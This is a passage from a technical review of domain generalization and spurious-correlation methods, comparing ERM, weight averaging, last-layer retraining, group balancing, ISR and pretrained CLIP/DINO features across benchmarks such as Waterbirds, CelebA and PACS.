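Model selection was easier here than for unseen domains. On six of the datasets, Yang and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when to stop training without using attribute labels. Compared with an oracle that stops when worst-group accuracy is highest, stopping when overall accuracy was highest lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points, while stopping when worst-class accuracy was highest lowered it by only 1.8 points. On CheXpert, the losses were 30.9 and 0.4 points, respectively.

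Overall accuracy is a poor guide on such data because a classifier can raise it by favouring the common class. Worst-class accuracy avoids this problem and requires only the ordinary labels. It works less well when the weak group is a small part of its class, like the blond men in CelebA, where the loss was 5.0 points. For unseen domains, worst-class accuracy would have to be measured without any images from the new domain.

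Yang and colleagues also warn against relying on worst-group accuracy alone. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of predictions for a class that are correct. In a medical test, lower precision could mean more false alarms.

### Methods that do beat ERM

Some methods have beaten DomainBed's ERM by several points. Most of them average the weights of networks or keep a network close to its pretrained state.

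*SWAD* (2021) averages the weights from many points along a single training run. The argument is that the average tends to lie in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss, and that such solutions are less sensitive to a change of domain. DiWA instead averages the weights of separately trained networks, for example 18 from a hyperparameter search. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that DiWA and ordinary ensembles, which average predictions, outperform ERM and generally the best specialized methods, but both require training many networks. MIRO adds a penalty that keeps the finetuned features informative about the pretrained ones.

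Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, asked how far ordinary training could go with similar techniques. They made four main changes to DomainBed's ERM:

- They trained until validation accuracy on the training domains stopped improving, instead of stopping after a fixed and fairly small number of steps.
- They then retrained on all the data from the training domains, including the validation images.
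- They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained with stronger augmentation.
- They averaged the weights over the course of training.

They also trained the new classifier briefly before finetuning the rest of the network, and let its normalization statistics adapt to the new data. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet.

| Method | Average accuracy | Gain over ERM |
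|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2 | – |
| CORAL | 64.5 | 0.3 |
| MIRO | 65.9 | 1.7 |
| SWAD | 66.9 | 2.7 |
| DiWA | 68.0 | 3.8 |
| MIRO with SWAD | 68.1 | 3.9 |
| ERM++ | 68.9 | 4.7 |
| ERM++ with MIRO | 69.4 | 5.2 |

Weight averaging contributed most. Leaving it out lowered the average by 3.0 points, compared with 1.3 for the better starting weights and 1.2 for retraining on all the data. Other methods added less to the stronger baseline. DiWA added 3.8 points to ERM but only 0.4 to ERM++, and MIRO's gain fell from 1.7 points to 0.5.

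ERM++ has an advantage in this table because the older methods started from weaker pretrained weights. Starting from those weaker weights, ERM++ reached 67.6%, slightly below DiWA. Across four pretrained versions of the same ResNet-50, average accuracy ranged from 62.3% to 68.4%, and the version with the lowest average was one of the best on ImageNet, the dataset used for pretraining. Teterwak and colleagues used the version with the highest average for ERM++. If they chose it by its accuracy on the held-out domains, this was a mild form of test-domain selection.

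None of these methods has a guarantee about how many training environments it needs. SWAD, DiWA and MIRO do not use environment labels to search for invariant features, and could run unchanged on a single training domain. Their success suggests that on these benchmarks, preserving what the network learned in pretraining and reducing the noise of finetuning have mattered more than comparing the training domains.

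### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly found the same narrow margins, but the largest also found clear exceptions. For *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight specialized methods on six datasets, using the same tuning procedure and training-domain validation for all.

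They conclude that the specialized methods offer "only marginal improvements" over ERM. This fits their results on sentiment analysis, where the best method reached 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but fits their other results less well. On EPIC-Kitchens, a dataset of kitchen activities, the best method using video and sound scored 64.9% against ERM's 59.8%. In diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, the MOOSA method reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%.

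MOOSA had a higher mean accuracy than ERM in all ten settings with several training domains, by an average of 3.5 points. Picking the best method after seeing the results overstates its advantage, but CMRF and JAT also beat ERM in all ten. The ranking of the methods was much less stable. For example, MBCD was the best on EPIC-Kitchens with video and sound but did worse than ERM on motor faults.

These gains are still weak evidence for learning invariant features from environments. MOOSA trains a network to reconstruct one kind of input from another and to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the inputs, and CMRF addresses competition between kinds of input. JAT does push features to be the same across domains, and it gained 1.9 points on average. All the methods scored far below networks trained on the target domain, which reached 99.9% on motor faults.

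*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) states that the effectiveness of domain generalization methods depends heavily on the evaluation protocol. It notes that an earlier activity recognition benchmark mainly compared training objectives, without studying how they interact with the rest of the training procedure.

*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested a new method in 384 runs. The method scored 0.8 to 3.0 points below ERM on all four datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.125 before correction for multiple tests). A two-sided sign test cannot give a lower p-value with only four datasets, so results from a few datasets can establish little about methods in general. The study also found that learning a separate scale for each training domain had no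 practically meaningful advantage over one shared scale. This comparison is close to the control missing from the DARE experiments, although DARE adjusts whole covariance matrices rather than a single number.

Papers that introduce new methods usually report gains, but the experimental conditions often make the gains hard to interpret. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports beating ERM on all five of DomainBed's natural-image datasets, using test-domain validation. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gained 2 to 4 points on frozen features. When the whole network was finetuned, in a test limited to the photographs in PACS, the method scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%.

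Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, offer a theoretical argument against ERM. They bound the error in a new domain by the training error plus terms for changes in class frequencies and in the features of each class. ERM directly reduces only the training error, so they add a loss that pulls together features of the same class from different domains. However, their bound on the change in features includes the diameter of the feature space, which this change can never exceed. The bound would therefore hold whatever the value of the added loss, and does not show that reducing it helps. Their tables also take the baselines' accuracies from earlier papers.

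### Shifts that arise in practice

*WILDS* (2021) collects eight datasets with shifts from real applications, such as tumour images from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. ERM did substantially worse on the new sources than on the training sources in all eight. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) lists ERM at 53.0% overall but 32.3% in the worst region on FMoW, a dataset of satellite images. A specialized method in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gained about one point on the same dataset.

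The result on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, looks much more impressive. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) introduced DCCL, which trains a network to give similar features to images of the same class from different domains. DCCL averaged 96.7% on Camelyon17, compared with 88.7% for ERM. On the wildlife dataset iWildCam, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 32.7, only slightly above ERM's 31.3.

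But ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 varies by more than that between papers. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP* lists it at 70.3%, 18 points below the figure in the DCCL paper. This is probably because the standard WILDS baseline trains a network from scratch on this dataset, while the DCCL experiments started from a pretrained ResNet-50. On iWildCam, where the standard baseline is also pretrained, the two papers report almost the same ERM scores, 31.0 and 31.3. Pretraining thus appears to have raised accuracy on Camelyon17 by about twice as much as the specialized method did.

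## Does a guarantee add anything to simple last-layer retraining?

ISR changes only how the final classifier uses a trained network's features. A simpler way to do this is to refit the last layer on data with equally many examples from each group. No theorem about the number of environments supports this method, yet its published scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are higher than those of ISR on an ERM network.

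### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call the method deep feature reweighting. It has three steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on the whole training set.
2. Take held-out data, meaning examples that the network did not train on, and discard examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest.
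3. Fit a new linear classifier to the frozen features of the remaining examples, and use it as the network's last layer.

On Waterbirds, the smallest groups in the validation set have 133 images each, so step 3 fits a classifier with 2,048 features to about 530 images. To limit overfitting, the researchers penalized the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, and averaged ten classifiers fitted to different random subsets. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was about 5 points lower on Waterbirds and 2 points lower on CelebA.

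The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM network before retraining | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
| Retrained on balanced held-out data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |
| Retrained on balanced training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 |
| GroupDRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

Retraining on held-out data did about as well as GroupDRO on the two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and 3 points worse on MultiNLI. It needs no group labels for the training set. It lowered average accuracy on both image datasets by about 4 points, weighting each group by its share of the training data.

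Retraining on balanced training data worked less well, especially on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues think this happened because the network had already fitted the rare training examples, so their features no longer resembled those of new examples from the same groups. To test this, they left CelebA's blond men out when training the network and used them only to retrain the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.7% to 89.0%.

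### What the network knew before retraining

To check whether Waterbirds networks had already learned to recognize the birds, Kirichenko and colleagues tested them on the same birds against a plain grey background. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background scored 73.8% for the worst group on ordinary images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained with a 100% correlation scored 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on grey images scored 95.5% on them. The first two networks could therefore recognize the birds almost as well as the third, but on ordinary images the background often led them to the wrong answer.

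A harder test used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a second picture below, such as a coat or a dress. The label depended on the lower picture, but the digit also predicted the label in training. When the digit was a perfect predictor, the networks scored 0% on images where it pointed to the wrong label. A linear classifier fitted to their features on balanced data could still identify the lower picture accurately when it was a digit or clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck.

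One of the controls weakens this result. Retraining the last layer of a network trained only on the upper digits gave 92.1% accuracy on the clothing, about the same as for the network trained on both halves. High accuracy after retraining therefore does not always mean that the network learned the invariant feature from its training data. But when the digit predicted the label 99% or 95% of the time, the network trained on both halves did better than the control on all the datasets.

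*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) tests whether robust training produces better features than ERM. The researchers trained networks with ERM, GroupDRO and two reweighting methods on six datasets, then retrained every network's last layer on balanced held-out data. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO scored 90.6% and ERM 68.8% before retraining, but afterwards GroupDRO scored 90.0% and ERM 91.1%. After retraining, no robust method beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points on any dataset.

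Retraining the last layer also did not improve the best GroupDRO networks, except on the satellite dataset FMOW, where the held-out images came from the same later years as the test images. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that GroupDRO succeeds mainly by finding a good last layer. The strong weight penalty that GroupDRO needs also seems to act mostly on the last layer. On CelebA, ERM networks trained without a weight penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it.

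On these datasets, then, ISR, GroupDRO and retraining are largely different ways to get the same improvement. This fits the small effect of adding ISR to GroupDRO on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. The gain of 2 to 3 points on CelebA fits less well, but it is an average over all of Wang and colleagues' networks, while the finding about retraining concerns only the best ones.

### Balancing the training data

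Balancing can also help without a separate retraining stage. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, discarded training examples until all groups were the same size, then trained the whole network on the rest. On Waterbirds this left 224 of the 4,795 images. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 87.1% for GroupDRO, and 85.6% on CelebA, compared with 86.9% for GroupDRO. These differences are within the variation between runs.

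MultiNLI was the exception, with 68.9% for subsampling and 78.0% for GroupDRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that its spurious correlation is too mild to justify discarding so much data, since only about 7% of the training examples contain a negation word. Deep feature reweighting partly avoids this loss of data because the network learns its features from all the examples and only the last layer needs a balanced set. It scored 74.7% on MultiNLI, between the other two methods.

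Balancing also has some theoretical support. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a result for maximum-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. If the data have heavy tails, so that extreme values are fairly common, discarding examples until the groups are the same size lowers the error on the worst group. Intuitively, a large group contains more extreme examples, and these can determine where the boundary goes. The result does not require any feature to be invariant across environments.

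### Retraining with fewer group labels

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested how much of the benefit remains without group labels. Their simplest method balances the held-out data by class instead of by group.

They also proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which compares the network at the end of training with a version from earlier in training. It picks held-out examples on which the two versions disagree, obtains their class labels, and finetunes the last layer on them. Rare groups are more common among these examples than in the data as a whole. The method can work with as few as 20 new class labels.

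The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9 | 67.2 | 69.2 |
| Class-balanced retraining | 92.6 | 73.7 | 64.7 |
| SELF | 93.0 | 83.9 | 70.7 |
| Group-balanced retraining | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 |

Waterbirds makes class balancing look better than it is. Its validation set already has equal numbers of each type of bird on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CelebA, which is a better test, class-balanced retraining was 13 points worse than group-balanced retraining. SELF closed most of that gap, but LaBonte and colleagues still used some group labels to choose its settings.

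They also reported a "free lunch". They split the training data in two, trained a network on one part, and retrained its last layer on the other, balancing the classes both times. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced ERM on all the data. The result was puzzling because the rare groups were as rare in the second part as in the first.

### Why does retraining work?

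Two of the same researchers and new colleagues returned to the puzzle in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). They first considered an explanation based on neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class average during long training. Large groups dominate that average, so the last layer could become biased towards them. Held-out examples would not collapse in the same way, so retraining on them might lead gradient descent towards a maximum-margin classifier that treats the groups more equally.

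To test the first half of this explanation, they measured

NC₁ = (1/k) · tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where k is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of features within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. The measure approaches zero as the features collapse. An exact calculation for a ResNet-50 would have needed about 150 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers estimated it with random vectors. They trained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and the comment dataset CivilComments for more than three times the usual number of steps. NC₁ fell early on and then levelled off well before reaching zero, and its values on training and held-out data were of similar size.

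The second half also failed. After ten times the usual number of retraining steps, the last layer was still some way from the maximum-margin solution. The correlation between a group's smallest margin on the held-out data and its test accuracy ranged from −0.14 to 0.53. The values near 0.5, mostly from CelebA, are not negligible. The slow convergence is stronger evidence, because the maximum-margin solution can't explain the accuracy of a classifier that never reaches it.

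Hill and colleagues then tested group balance by varying the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of that of the common ones. They did this separately for the training and retraining data, keeping the total amount of data in each stage fixed. For a fair comparison, they also gave the held-out data to the ERM networks that were not retrained.

Retraining helped substantially only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it hurt when they were worse balanced. At a given balance, retraining gave roughly the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network by ERM. Across settings, the average correlation between the accuracies of ERM and retraining was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.75 on CelebA and about 0.8 on MultiNLI. These correlations are less direct evidence than the comparison at equal balance, because two accuracies can be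 correlated even if one is always much higher. A small transformer showed the same pattern on Waterbirds and CelebA.

The results explain much of the "free lunch". Without balancing, retraining on equally skewed data was no better than ERM. Balancing the classes partly balances the groups, even without group labels. In CelebA, it raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to about 2.9%, because it makes blond people half of the data. It can't do this in MultiNLI, where the classes are already equally common. The earlier comparison also used a poor baseline, since the form of class balancing that LaBonte and colleagues applied to ERM damages networks on CelebA and CivilComments.

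A few combinations of balancing methods still beat every ERM network by more than a standard deviation, and Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples chosen for retraining may matter. Equal groups are not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. The researchers also say that no substantial theory explains why ERM learns the invariant features that retraining depends on.

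### Some forms of balancing backfire

There are three common ways to balance groups: discard examples from the large groups, draw examples from the small groups more often, or give the small groups more weight in the loss. These methods can produce very different networks. When Hill and colleagues trained whole networks, drawing from the small groups more often or giving them more weight made worst-group accuracy collapse during training on CelebA and CivilComments. Weighting also caused a collapse on MultiNLI. Discarding examples from the large groups avoided these collapses.

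Idrissi and colleagues offer a likely reason. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, and nothing penalizes large coefficients, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin boundary regardless of how the examples are weighted, so reweighting loses its effect as training continues. Discarding examples can still change the boundary because it can remove some of the examples that determine it. In their experiments, choosing only among weakly regularized networks lowered the performance of group reweighting by 12 points on average and that of subsampling by only 1.5.

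The choice between sampling groups equally and discarding examples also matters when retraining the last layer. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 67.7% when they drew equally often from each group in the held-out data and 88.3% with deep feature reweighting, which discards examples. Deep feature reweighting also uses a penalty and averaging, which may explain part of the difference.

When only class labels are available, discarding examples to balance the classes can shrink a group that is already small. In Waterbirds, this would reduce the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

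### How the label requirements compare with ISR's

The table shows what each method uses besides ordinary class labels.

| Method | Extra labels on training data | Group labels on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Group labels | To choose settings |
| Group subsampling | Group labels | To choose settings |
| ISR on an ERM network | Environment labels only | To choose the network |
| Deep feature reweighting | None | To fit the last layer and choose the penalty |
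| SELF | None | To choose settings |
| Class-balanced retraining | None | None |

On these datasets, an environment label and a class label together identify the group, so ISR's requirement for environment labels is stronger than it looks. However, ISR can work with labels for only some of the training examples.

Group labels also matter for choosing settings. When Idrissi and colleagues selected networks by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the seven methods they tested lost between 10 and 24 points on average. A method that is fitted without group labels may therefore still need them to reach its published score.

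ISR is most comparable to retraining on balanced training data, since both fit the classifier to training examples and use held-out groups only for selection. ISR-Cov reached 82.5% on Waterbirds, 79.7% on CelebA and 74.2% on MultiNLI, while retraining reached 90.2%, 80.7% and 71.5%. Retraining is clearly ahead only on Waterbirds. Deep feature reweighting has a larger lead on CelebA, but this seems to be because it uses fresh examples, which ISR could in principle use too.

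However, these scores are not directly comparable because they come from different base networks. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 62.9% for Wang and colleagues, 74.9% for Kirichenko and colleagues, and 85.5% for Idrissi and colleagues, who tried 50 combinations of settings and selected by worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, it was about 47% in the first two studies and 79.7% in the third.

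ERM scores are a poor measure of feature quality, so matching them would not solve the problem. One of Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds networks, trained with a stronger weight penalty, scored only 24.1% before last-layer retraining but 88.0% after it.

### When balancing is impossible

The evidence so far suggests that last-layer retraining succeeds mostly because its data are balanced across groups, and that invariance theory adds little. With a few hundred to a few thousand held-out examples, retraining matches GroupDRO on two of the three datasets. But all of these experiments retrain on examples from every group. Even when Kirichenko and colleagues excluded images of blond men from the network's initial training, they used such images to fit the last layer.

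The case for invariance methods is stronger when a group is missing. Suppose there are no waterbirds on land, and that the first feature represents the bird and the second the background, each with variance 1. The averages are (−1, −2) for landbirds on land, (−1, 2) for landbirds on water and (1, 2) for waterbirds on water. Making these three groups equally large does not remove the correlation between bird type and background, because every bird on land is still a landbird.

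ISR-Mean can instead compare the two groups of landbirds. Their averages differ by (0, 4), so it removes the background feature and keeps the bird feature. A boundary halfway between the remaining averages is right 84.1% of the time in each of the four groups, including the missing one. This works only if the background shifts the features of waterbirds in the same direction as those of landbirds.

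Unseen domains are a more extreme case, since there are no examples from the test domain to use for balancing. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that it is not straightforward to apply deep feature reweighting to domain generalization, or DARE to spurious correlations.

An experiment could separate the two views by fitting four last layers to the same frozen features and the same examples. Two would use the original group proportions and two would use balanced groups. In each pair, one layer would keep the spurious directions that ISR finds and the other would exclude them. If excluding them did not help after balancing, ISR would add nothing where every group is available. A second test would leave one group out of the training, retraining and selection data and measure accuracy on that group.

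Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kirichenko and colleagues included both ISR and a balanced refit in their main comparisons. The nearest test is in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Their method, SCER, adds a penalty to a worst-group loss. The penalty discourages the classifier from relying on differences between the average features of the same class in different environments, which are similar to the differences ISR-Mean removes. SCER also rewards reliance on differences between classes in the same environment.

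The argument uses a Gaussian model in which some groups almost never appear in training. If s is the classifier's response to the spurious difference and c is its response to the class difference, both relative to the noise, the error on those groups is Φ((s − c)/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Lowering s therefore reduces the error on these rare groups.

Park and colleagues tested this on a two-class version of Coloured MNIST in which a quarter of the labels are wrong. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent when colour matches the label in 80% or 99% of training examples, and when one of the four groups is missing.

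| Method | 80% | 99% | One group missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| Resampling | 72.2 | 45.4 | 16.3 |
| GroupDRO | 73.1 | 38.7 | 44.1 |
| SCER | 73.6 | 56.0 | 59.6 |

The penalty made almost no difference when every group had plenty of examples. When one group was missing, SCER did 15 points better than GroupDRO and 43 points better than resampling. This is what we would expect if invariance methods help mainly where balancing fails.

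The validation data for this dataset were balanced, though, so the missing group probably influenced the choice of settings. A user with such data could have retrained the last layer on them, but the main comparison does not include last-layer retraining. SCER also trains the whole network, so its advantage could come from better features, which ISR cannot provide.

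## What changes when the features come from large pretrained models?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained or finetuned a network on the benchmark's own training data before freezing it, so its features could encode the spurious correlation along with the task. Researchers can instead take frozen features directly from a large pretrained model and fit a linear classifier to them, which is called linear probing.

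Such features usually come from CLIP or DINO. CLIP trains on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, learning to give each image and its caption similar feature vectors. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learn from images alone. Finetuning may damage such features. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* plots PACS features before and after finetuning with ERM. Images of the same class are connected across domains in the pretrained network and scattered after finetuning, though this evidence is only visual.

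Using a pretrained model also brings in its pretraining data, which may already include the "unseen" domain.

### ISR on CLIP features

Wang and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to frozen CLIP features for Waterbirds, using a vision transformer called ViT-B/32. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Classifier and measure | No ISR | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, worst group | 53.0 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
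| ERM, average | 76.4 | 90.3 | 76.8 |
| Reweighting, worst group | 82.5 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| Reweighting, average | 87.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |

The plain classifier's 53.0% is lower than the finetuned ERM networks' 62.9%. Unlike CLIP's pretraining data, the Waterbirds training set was built to pair waterbirds with water. Varied pretraining evidently does not stop a classifier from relying on the background if the classifier's training data are skewed.

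ISR-Mean did 16 points better than ISR-Cov on the ERM classifier, whereas ISR-Cov did 6 points better on finetuned ERM networks. The first result is the opposite of what the theorems would suggest, since with two environments ISR-Cov should do at least as well if its assumptions hold. One possible reason is that the covariance estimates are noisy, because so few training images show waterbirds on land. The features representing the bird may also vary more on one background than on the other, contrary to the model's assumptions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

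Reweighting without ISR did 11 points better than ISR-Mean on the ERM classifier. Part of this lead may come from balancing the classes rather than from dealing with the background. About 77% of the training images show landbirds, so an unweighted classifier leans towards that class. Reweighting the groups corrects this, but ISR does not. The averages fit this explanation, since landbirds are the majority in the test set too, and ISR-Mean with ERM has the highest average accuracy in the table.

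With CLIP features, adding ISR-Mean to reweighting gained 2.6 points, compared with 0.3 points with networks finetuned on Waterbirds. The resulting 85.1% is still below the 87.7% that a finetuned ResNet-50 reaches with reweighting alone. The standard deviations are below 0.4 points, but they don't measure variation across pretrained models because every run used the same CLIP network.

### Telling the classifier about the domain

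Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, give the classifier a description of the domain as an extra input, both in training and at test time, instead of looking for invariant features. Their method, domain-informed ERM, learns a function f(x, m) of the image x and the description m, while ordinary "pooled" ERM learns a function f(x) of the image alone.

The method has a guarantee for problems with posterior drift, where the best label for the same input depends on the domain. For example, two people may rate the same sentence differently. The guarantee uses two quantities:

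- γ is the smallest lead, in probability, of the most likely label over the runner-up, given the input and the description.
- ε is the probability that two descriptions drawn independently for the same input lead to different best labels.

The best domain-informed classifier then has an error rate at least γε/2 lower than the best pooled classifier's. A pooled classifier must choose one label per input, so when the informed classifier's label differs between two descriptions, the pooled classifier disagrees with it on at least one. The two therefore disagree at least ε/2 of the time, and each disagreement adds at least γ to the probability of error. If γ is 0.4 and ε is 0.3, the informed classifier's error rate is at least 6 percentage points lower.

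This result compares the best possible classifiers, as if the learner had unlimited data. It does not establish how many training domains are enough to find them, so it is not a few-environment guarantee. It also concerns the average error over randomly drawn domains, not the worst case.

If one classifier is optimal in every domain, a description of the domain offers no theoretical gain. Zhu and colleagues argue that this holds for common image benchmarks, because a drawing of a dog and a photograph of a dog have the same label. A description can still help if the classifier is too simple. Suppose the correct threshold is 1 in a domain where x lies between 0 and 2, and 5 in a domain where x lies between 4 and 6. A linear classifier that takes only x as input has the same threshold in both domains. If the first domain supplies 60% of the data, the best single threshold is 1, which misclassifies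 half of the second domain, or 20% of all examples. A linear classifier that also takes the description as input can move the threshold and make no errors. Zhu and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears as the classifiers become flexible enough to represent the optimal rule.

They tested this on PACS, using a small language model to convert descriptions such as "a pencil sketch" into features. They joined these text features to frozen image features and fitted a linear classifier. In the network names, S, B and L stand for small, base and large, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides an image into.

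| Frozen network | Pooled ERM accuracy | Gain from the description | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 95.0% | 0.4 points | 8% |
| CLIP B/16 | 96.7% | 0.1 points | 3% |
| CLIP L/14 | 98.6% | 0.0 points | 0% |
| DINOv2 S/14 | 87.6% | 1.4 points | 11% |
| DINOv2 B/14 | 93.8% | 0.3 points | 6% |
| DINOv2 L/14 | 96.1% | 0.3 points | 7% |
| DINOv3 S/16 | 91.7% | 1.6 points | 20% |
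| DINOv3 B/16 | 91.3% | 2.7 points | 31% |
| DINOv3 L/16 | 95.4% | 0.8 points | 17% |

In each family, the largest network gained less than the smallest, as Zhu and colleagues expected. But the gain did not shrink steadily with size in DINOv3, where the base network gained most. Nearly all of that network's gain came from photographs, where accuracy rose from 79.6% to 90.8%. Accuracy on the other three domains changed by less than half a percentage point.

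Some of the pattern arises because a classifier that is right 98.6% of the time has little room to improve. Measured by the share of errors removed, the small and large DINOv3 networks benefited about equally. The experiment also tests the theory only indirectly, because the theory concerns more flexible classifiers, while the experiment changed the features and always used a linear classifier. With a linear classifier, a description can only raise or lower each class's score by a fixed amount for the whole domain, and it cannot change the weight given to any image feature.

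The results were very different on a dataset of sentences whose annotators often disagreed about the sentiment. Adding the annotator's demographic profile raised the accuracy of a finetuned BERT model from 49.1% to 90.5%, while IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL, which lack the profile at test time, scored between 48.1% and 49.1%. With frozen features, the profile added less than 1 point when the classifier was linear but 23 to 30 points when it was a small neural network, which fits the point about fixed shifts. However, 90.5% is surprisingly high for a prediction from demographics. The profiles have twelve attributes, enough to single out many individuals. If the same people annotated both the training and test data, the model may partly have learned to recognize them.

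### Does pretraining matter more than the algorithm?

The PACS results suggest that the choice of pretrained network affects accuracy more than the description does. Pooled ERM ranged from 87.6% to 98.6% across the nine networks, a difference of 11 points, while the description never added more than 2.7 points. Part of the 11-point difference reflects network size as well as pretraining data.

Recent papers on new methods support this. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) reports that a finetuned CLIP network averages 77.0% over three benchmarks, and 78.1% with the paper's method added. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) compares methods across a range of pretrained networks and finds that the advantage of other leading methods often falls close to zero or becomes negative when the network is strong. It reports that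 its own method keeps its advantage on every network, but other researchers need to test this claim.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares ten algorithms under different kinds of pretraining. DomainBed's usual ResNet-50 has supervised pretraining, in which it learned to predict the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of mostly photographic images. MoCo is a self-supervised alternative that uses the images without their labels. The table gives average accuracy in percent over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and NICO++.

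| Algorithm | ResNet-50, supervised | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 |
| GroupDRO | 67.6 | 64.9 | 71.3 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| Fishr | 70.2 | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |

IRM never beat ERM on average, trailing it by 2.1 points with supervised pretraining but only 0.2 with either version of MoCo. SWAD came first every time. Fishr, which, like IRM, seeks a form of invariance, fell from third place to eighth with MoCo-v2.

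Small differences in score can produce these changes in rank, because seven of the ten algorithms were within 1.4 points of each other with MoCo-v2. The three columns also differ in more than pretraining, since Yu and colleagues took most of the supervised results from earlier work and, in their own runs, used two test domains at a time on DomainNet and NICO++.

With CLIP, however, the method of finetuning can matter a lot. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared methods on an open version of CLIP in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, averaging accuracy over five DomainBed datasets. Without any training on these datasets, the network reached 71.5% by matching each image to the most similar class name. Finetuning it with ERM lowered this to 65.5%, and CORAL reached 65.0%. CLIPood, which keeps the finetuned network close to the original, reached 78.1%.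 That is 12.6 points above ERM, a larger difference than most changes of pretraining produce. But, as with MIRO, the gain came from preserving what the network had learned in pretraining.

### Has the model already seen the test domain?

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes pretraining as a source of information leakage, because using a pretrained model also means using its entire pretraining dataset. If CLIP has seen millions of sketches, holding out the sketches in PACS no longer makes them an unseen domain.

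Yu and colleagues looked for leakage in ImageNet pretraining by comparing linear probing, which relies more on the pretrained features, with finetuning, which relies more on the training domains. On Office-Home, linear probing did better, 67.9% to 65.5%. On PACS, the two did about equally well when tested on photographs, but on sketches linear probing reached 45.9% and finetuning 77.1%. In most cases, linear probing did better relative to finetuning the more closely the test domain resembled ImageNet.

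This shows that much of the performance on photographs comes from pretraining, but it doesn't prove that the test images or their domain leaked into the pretraining data. Yu and colleagues note that earlier theory predicts finetuning can distort good features and then do worse under a strong shift. That could happen even if the pretraining and test data didn't overlap.

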